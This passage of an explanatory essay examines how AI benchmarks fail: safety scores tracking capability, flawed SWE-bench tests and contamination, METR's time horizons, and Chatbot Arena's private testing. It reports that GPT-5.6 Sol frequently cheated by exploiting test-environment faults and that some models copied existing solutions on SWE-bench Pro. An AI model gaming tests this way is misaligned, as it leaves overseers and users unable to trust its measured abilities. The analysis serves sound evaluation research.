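Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the model's result on ability test *j*, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread, and the weights *w*ⱼ make the models' total scores differ as much as possible. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this total score and each safety benchmark, after reversing some benchmarks so that a higher result always meant a safer model.

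| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
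| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general ability. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model, and then claim the model was safer.

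They show how this can happen with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common metric in which lower is better, adds the calibration error to the average of *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance that an answer is right. If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated and have zero calibration error. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05, so the stronger model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a metric that uses only the calibration error had 20.1%.

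In this case the formula proves that the metric mixes two things. A correlation alone is weaker evidence. Among children, weight rises with height, but bathroom scales still measure weight. Similarly, if stronger models repeat fewer misconceptions, a valid test of misconceptions will correlate with ability. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They say that when a sound safety benchmark correlates with ability, the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on something else. That is good advice about priorities, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

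Their choice of models and benchmarks may also have raised the figures. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest then available to download. Such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations, as including very bad translation systems did for BLEU. They also counted GPQA, a graduate-level science test, as a safety benchmark because its designers hoped to use it in experiments on supervising AI, but a science test can be expected to track ability.

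### Later tests

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out a broader check based on Campbell and Fiske's procedure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or nearly identical results, and grouped the rest by what their designers said they measured. If the benchmarks measured what their designers said, those in the same group should have ranked the models more similarly than those in different groups.

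Tests of the same ability gave similar results, but tests of different abilities mostly did too. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, correlated about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often gave different results. Two tests of bias, or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, could rank the models quite differently. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with tests of ability than with other tests in their own group, although the correlation with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. This supports Ren's general finding with newer models and more benchmarks, and the pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

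When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks marked by a language model from all the others, they found that using the same marking method predicted similar rankings, but testing the same concept did not. Two questionnaires can likewise produce similar results because they share a format.

They also examined BBQ, a widely used test of bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy agreed more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found something similar for the BBQ questions whose passages do contain the answer, and criticised Google DeepMind for reporting results on them as evidence of safety. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is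 often the only measure of bias in companies' recent announcements.

Well-made safety tests may still agree only weakly, because a term like "bias" may cover several separate things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing the groups. Their results still count against combining such tests into one safety score, because a reader could not tell which kind of safety had improved. The clearest case is refusal, where models that turn down more harmful requests also tend to turn down more harmless ones, so researchers built separate tests for excessive refusal.

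*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares two kinds of benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. One kind tests whether a model behaves safely as an agent, and the other tests whether it can judge the records of what an agent did. The paper found a correlation near zero between how rarely models completed harmful tasks and how well they recognised harmless records, though the figure was unstable in small groups of models. On this evidence, a company should not treat a model's skill at judging other agents as a sign that it will act safely itself.

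### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

Travis LaCroix and Sasha Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical a system is. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A researcher could score a car's software by how often it agrees with most players, but what most players say they would do may not be what anyone ought to do. The game's scenarios also resemble the dilemmas that philosophers invent to bring out conflicts between moral theories, and LaCroix and Luccioni say such dilemmas have no right answer by design.

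They argue more generally that a benchmark compares a system's outputs with correct answers. An ethics benchmark therefore assumes that moral questions have correct answers and that we can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Some think that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think that all of them are false. Even if there are moral facts, no dataset can cover every situation a system will meet, and a rare mistake may be terrible.

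The general argument shows that researchers can't take moral facts for granted, but not that an ethics benchmark is impossible. The point about rare situations also applies to cancer diagnosis, where a test can still give a useful error rate for ordinary cases. The objections are most convincing against a single number labelled "ethical". LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values than ethics, because the word "values" prompts people to ask whose they are. A score described as agreement with Moral Machine players would avoid most of their objections, since its designers would claim no more than they had measured.

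Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite this argument but think people can still justify a metric for a particular value in a particular setting. They begin with the purpose a concept ought to serve. They suggest that the purpose of fairness is to guide how people deal with one another in a way that promotes social harmony and trust. The next step is to choose a specific interpretation of the concept, called a conception, that serves this purpose in the setting, and only after that to look for something to measure.

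One analysis of a bank's lending system applies the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. In simulations by other researchers, the outcome that hurt applicants most was getting a loan they couldn't repay, and equal approval rates sometimes left the disadvantaged group worse off by giving it more of those loans. On Rawls's view, the bank should therefore compare how often the system makes this mistake in each group. In medical diagnosis, where missing a disease may be the most harmful error, the same reasoning could favour comparing how often the system misses it in each group.

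Insurance shows how the choice of a conception of fairness changes the metric. Many health schemes charge everyone the same premium because members have agreed to share one another's risks, so the natural measure of fairness is how much premiums differ and whether everyone can afford them. With car insurance, drivers usually share only the cost of bad luck with others whose risks are similar, so the right check is whether groups that pay the same premium have the same expected damages. Demographic parity would be the wrong metric here because safer drivers would subsidise riskier ones.

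This method doesn't resolve the disagreement. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that the loan example relies on Rawls without defending him, and that the worst-off drivers might do better if others subsidised them. They also say that what matters is the purpose a concept ought to have, since a society might use the word "justice" to oppress a group. People who disagree about fairness will probably also disagree about its proper purpose.

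But the method makes a choice of metric easier to challenge. When the theory doesn't settle which conception to use, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend publishing the chosen conception and the reasons for it. A bank that followed this advice would report the rate of unaffordable loans in each group and explain that it chose this measure because such loans harm applicants most. A critic who cares more about equal approval could then dispute the reason as well as the number.

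## Who decides what counts as a pass when the specification is incomplete?

When a specification leaves something open, whoever writes the marking rule or runs the test decides what counts as a pass. If dermatologists disagreed about a mole in the skin-image test, for example, the organisers would still have to label it before calculating recall. If it was one of the five cancers System B missed, relabelling it benign would raise the system's recall from 90% to about 92%. Similar decisions have changed scores by much more in recent tests of coding, long tasks and reasoning.

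### Hidden tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench (2023) tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Its designers took each problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where someone reported it and a contributor fixed it. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code, called a patch.

The patch succeeds only if it passes all of the project's own tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and should continue to, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, so it has to work out from the report what they will check.

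Contributors wrote these tests to check a fix they had already chosen, not to define a task for other people. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original fix added a function named "get_annotation", and the tests call it by that name. The user's report never mentions the name, so a patch can do everything the user asked and still fail. In another case, the contributor had fixed three faults at once. The tests check all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

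OpenAI had already tried to remove such problems. In 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon began to quote results on this set when they released new models. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

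OpenAI chose 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't give. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI found flaws in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of the 138 it had picked because models struggled with them, and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The overall share would be higher if some of the other 362 also have flaws. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the error rate at between 5% and 10%, partly because the projects had accepted all the original fixes. Their acceptance is a good reason to think those fixes were correct, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept a different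 correct fix.

If the 82 flawed problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the description, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description word for word.

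Contamination makes the flawed tests more misleading, because a model that remembers an unstated name will pass a test that demands it, while a good programmer who has never seen the project will fail. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Its examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

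The projects are open source, so anyone could have read the tests, but OpenAI published its audit 18 months after it released SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### The replacement

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to this benchmark because models were approaching the ceiling of the old one, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

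In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review of them, AI agents ran the tests and examined the code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Even the number of broken tasks therefore depended on who was judging. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share could be higher than both figures.

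Some tests were too lenient, checking so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

The pass rate is consistent with some tests being too strict and others too lenient. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed. If 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that its instructions left out. Removing the broken tasks could therefore lower one model's score and raise another's.

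OpenAI has an interest in which of these benchmarks people trust because its models compete on them. But both audits cast doubt on its own high scores, and the first audit published examples that outsiders can check. Artificial Analysis had earlier dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had found that some models were copying existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

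### What a project would accept

A patch can pass fair tests and still be one that the project's maintainers wouldn't want. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards on SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). It asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them who had written the patches. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

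The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and approved only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all 47 at the time. METR treated 68% as the practical maximum, so a model whose patches were approved 34% of the time would receive an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests.

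The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed a real fault. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those should fail if the specification asks for a patch that the maintainers can add to their project, but not if it asks only for a fix to the issue.

The models had only one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR found that scores under the maintainers' standard were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the evidence for this was weak. When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a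 year and was not statistically significant.

An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the patches. Its tasks were much harder. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, performance also dropped substantially in this comparison when people judged the work as a whole.

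In METR's maintainer study, the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This may be consistent with the higher rate in OpenAI's first audit, because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct patch, whether or not they had. OpenAI had also chosen problems that a strong model kept failing. And with only 27 issues, METR's result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%.

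### How METR measures task length

METR is better known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study the chart closely and that AI companies have fought to outdo one another on it. The measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is likely to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

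METR tests models on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of unusually slow attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses estimates. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

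*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which *P* is one half, and *β* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. For example, if *h* is 2 hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

Real results don't follow the curve exactly, because some tasks are hard for reasons other than their length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

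Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, since each has a clear goal and a program can usually score it. It also says its human times are probably longer than someone familiar with the work would need, and suggests reading them as times for a new hire or freelancer. If METR's sample took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The models' ranking would not change, but the claim that a model can do a day's work would be wrong.

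### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

The tasks also don't specify what to do when a model breaks the rules. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Programs and people flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure.

The ruling on how to treat cheating attempts had attracted little attention for most models. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested on the same harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

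| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If the time horizon doubled about every four months, as in METR's earlier trend, that increase would take roughly a year and a half.

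None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure shows users how often the model completes the work as instructed, but it underrates a model that could have succeeded honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for results that nobody could use. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several informative long tasks, and it could also inflate the model's score if the model cheats mostly on tasks that it can't otherwise do. All three figures count any cheating that METR failed to detect as honest success.

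METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard rule put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while counting the cheating as success raised the estimate by an order of magnitude. METR published all the figures and said that none was a robust measurement.

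METR still assessed the model, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. This is reasonable, but if the trend is a reason to disbelieve a very high score, the test can't also provide independent evidence that progress has stayed on trend.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

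### Revisions to the time horizon

METR has revised other parts of its method more than once. In January 2026, it changed its tasks and the software that runs them, and estimated new horizons for 14 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones. In March, it corrected a mistake in regularisation, a statistical technique that discourages extreme fits. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less (METR, 2026). METR explains that such statistical choices matter more as models complete most of the available tasks.

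METR needs failures as well as successes to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model's chance of success drops to one half. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, the data no longer show where that point is. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours.

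In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. Nobody could write an automatic test for "useful", so the researchers openly decided what counted as a pass, case by case, but another laboratory's researchers might decide differently.

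*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. This is a second-hand account of METR's results, so the figures may be inexact.

OpenAI's records of its own research suggest a much shorter horizon. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents also succeeded more often on tasks that involved monitoring a training run (79%) than on those that involved launching one (35%).

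In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from company data like these that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The figures are evidence against reading METR's horizon as a general measure of how much work an agent can take over, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly. OpenAI used different tasks and estimated for itself how long they were and whether the agent had succeeded, so the two percentages don't refer to the same kind of pass.

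### Which system took the test?

The disputed decision on ARC-AGI-3 was about the system being tested rather than its answers. The benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must discover the rules. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model on the same day in September: 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

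The difference is mainly in how the harness manages context, the text a model can consider at once. A long game can produce more observations than fit, so the software has to shorten or drop some. The Standard harness does not depend on any one company's tools, while the Provider Adapter uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The lower score therefore measures Astra's performance in common software, and the higher one measures its performance together with part of OpenAI's own system.

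Neither score is a mistake, because the specification did not settle whether "GPT-6 Astra" meant the model alone or the model with its maker's tools. Similarly, GSM8K's designers had not settled whether a model could use a calculator. The harness alone does not account for the extra 37 points, because the model still had to work out what to do in the games.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits only the higher score, since a best score of 62.7% leaves plenty of room for improvement. The foundation treated the lower figure as the fair basis for comparing models. It also said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Even a perfect score would not establish that without evidence that the benchmark measures general intelligence (construct validity). The foundation published both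 figures and named the harness for each, so readers could see what had changed, and neither figure was a later correction of the other. Both scores now describe an older model, because OpenAI has since released a newer one, which Zvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

As with training on the test task, which score is more useful depends on the reader. The higher one suits customers who will use OpenAI's tools, and the lower one suits researchers comparing training methods. But even running every model with the same software isn't perfectly neutral, because a model trained to work with particular tools may lose more without them.

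Other testers choose differently. The Center for AI Safety gives every model on its dashboard the same set-up. METR tries each model on a separate group of practice tasks and then picks a suitable harness, which may be a company's own product, such as OpenAI's Codex. METR's approach is more likely to bring out what each model can do, but the result then depends partly on the tester's skill at choosing a harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score would also require knowing how the rival performs with its own maker's tools.

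## What happens to a metric when people compete on it?

When people compete on a metric, scores tend to rise faster than the quality they are meant to measure, and sometimes the quality doesn't rise at all. The size of this gap depends on the errors in the metric, how hard people optimize for it, and whether they can choose which scores to publish. Competition has also brought real improvement in some well-documented contests.

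### Two laws about targets

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England who stated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had hoped to control the growth of money using its past statistical relationship with interest rates, but the relationship broke down. Goodhart wrote that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

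The psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with the statistics that governments use to judge social programmes. He thought that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more it will face "corruption pressures" and distort the activity it is there to monitor. His point about distorting the activity goes beyond Goodhart's. If a district pays teachers by exam results, the results may become a worse guide to what pupils know, and pupils may also learn less because lessons turn into exam practice.

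*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that people now use both laws much more broadly than their originators did. The paper distinguishes four ways in which pursuing a proxy can break its connection with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when people select on a score that contains error. If 20 models of similar ability take a 500-question test, part of the winner's lead probably comes from lucky guesses.

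In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed correctly until the wind exceeds the instrument's design limits. Perspective's toxicity scores likewise became less reliable once researchers had altered language models to lower those scores.

Causal Goodhart happens when people change something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may often be better because informative answers take more words. If developers reward length, they will get longer answers that are no more informative.

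In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras. A company does something similar if it enters a specially tuned model on a leaderboard and releases a different one.

### Luck at the top

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest of the four and the only one that nobody can avoid, since every inexact metric has it. Suppose a system's score *M* is its true quality *Q* plus an error *E*:

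*M* = *Q* + *E*

Suppose also that *Q* and *E* are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. If a system scores 2, its quality and its luck are equally likely explanations, so on average each contributed half. Its expected quality is therefore 1. When the two curves have different variances, *V*_Q for quality and *V*_E for error, the rule becomes

expected quality = *M* × *V*_Q / (*V*_Q + *V*_E)

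If a longer test reduced the error variance to a quarter of the quality variance, a score of 2 would imply an expected quality of 1.6.

The highest scorer is still the best choice here, because a system that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Applying the rule requires knowing roughly how large the errors are.

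Choosing the entry with the highest score can be useless or even harmful if a few scoring errors are enormous. If a bug in the scoring program adds 50 points to a handful of entries regardless of quality, those entries fill the top of the ranking, and choosing the winner is little better than choosing at random. If triggering the bug also makes a system worse, choosing the winner does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong one. They prove that which one occurs depends on how common very large errors are.

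Luck matters even more when a developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose all the versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance along a bell curve. The table shows how far the best score will exceed the true level on average, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance error in one score).

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
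|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A single version has about a 2% chance of scoring two or more standard errors too high. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one does is about 46%.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Developers have been able to test several versions in this way on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site began in 2023 as an academic project, became a company called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena.

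Counting wins would be unfair to a model that had faced strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and assumes that

probability that *i* beats *j* = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A wins two thirds of its votes against model B, and B wins two thirds against model C, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit exactly. Model A should then beat C 80% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. The site converts the strengths into ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

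This inference works only if the models' relative strengths stay the same, and they may change if visitors start asking different kinds of question. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models while the mix of questions changed, and found that withdrawing one model halfway through altered the final order of the others. They also found that 205 of the site's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although only 47 were officially listed as retired.

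### Twenty-seven private versions

Singh and colleagues audited the site from January 2024 to April 2025, using records of about two million votes on models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the audit after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its commercial rivals.

The site let developers test unreleased models under false names and withdraw them without publishing the scores. Between January and March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. They identified the makers by asking the models who made them, so they may have misattributed some.

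It is less clear how much the private tests raised anyone's rating. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but the detailed account gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it would vanish as new votes arrived. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the original simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that its result depended on how much variation the researchers assumed.

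Luck alone could plausibly produce the operators' figure. If each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating among 50 equally good versions will be about 11 points too high, and the highest among 27 about 10. With fewer votes, the standard error might be 11 points, as in one of Cohere's own tests, and the highest of 27 ratings would then be about 22 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that voters actually preferred.

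Cohere tested the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of a model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. But a developer who could publish just the higher score would still gain four places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference.

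LMArena also argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good defence of private testing as a development tool, but a weaker one of the public ranking, which compares a company's best of 27 attempts with a rival's only attempt. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena had not addressed this selective publication, which also hides how many of a company's attempts did badly.

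The two sides disagree about whether the arrangement was secret. LMArena said it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could use it, capacity permitting. The *Chatbot Arena Policy* did offer anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its reply to the study, LMArena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow all developers to test multiple versions, so smaller laboratories may well not have known they could.

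### Who received the data

Private models also gave their developers data, because a developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the site sends it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of votes. The highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

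LMArena objected that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama, and that open models' true share was 40.9%. But the paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total.

Prompts from one month can help a developer prepare for the next. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with a Llama model on 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

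| Share of training data from the site | Wins against the Llama model | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that no people had voted in this experiment, so the gain might not carry over to the real leaderboard. The paper reports that results on these prompts usually agree closely with the site's rankings, but that agreement may not hold for models trained to do well on the prompts.

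Singh and colleagues take the model's flat MMLU scores as a sign that it had adapted to the site without improving more generally. This is weak evidence, because a multiple-choice exam would not detect better conversation. The model may have learned habits that please that site's visitors, or it may have become more useful to people who ask similar questions elsewhere.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its Maverick model quickly reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because they thought some lower-ranked models were better. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get.

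The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom version tuned to human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the public version of Maverick to the site and promised to change their rules.

Choosing the best of 27 versions might inflate a rating by 10 or 20 points, but the published rating would still be for the model people use. If a developer enters a different model from the one it releases, the rating doesn't measure the released model, even with more votes.

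Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, discussed the release in a January 2026 interview. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. They treat this as an admission of manipulation. His former role makes his testimony important, but in the remarks they quote he doesn't say which benchmarks were affected or by how much.

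Tuning a model to please voters can be legitimate. LMArena argued that it is good when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, and it has worked on separating the effects of tone and formatting from those of helpfulness. Its argument is strongest for conversation, where pleasing the user is part of the task. It is weaker for factual questions, because a visitor who asks about a medicine may prefer the friendlier answer without being able to tell which one is correct.

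### Changes to the rules

By September 2025, LMArena's policy stated that all developers could test several versions of a model. LMArena was also marking the rating of any model it had tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. The new votes correct for most of the luck in a winning score, provided that they outweigh the old ones.

Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addressed the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a rating published shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. If the public model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

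Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither measure. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, subject to capacity, and receive the results privately, though Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

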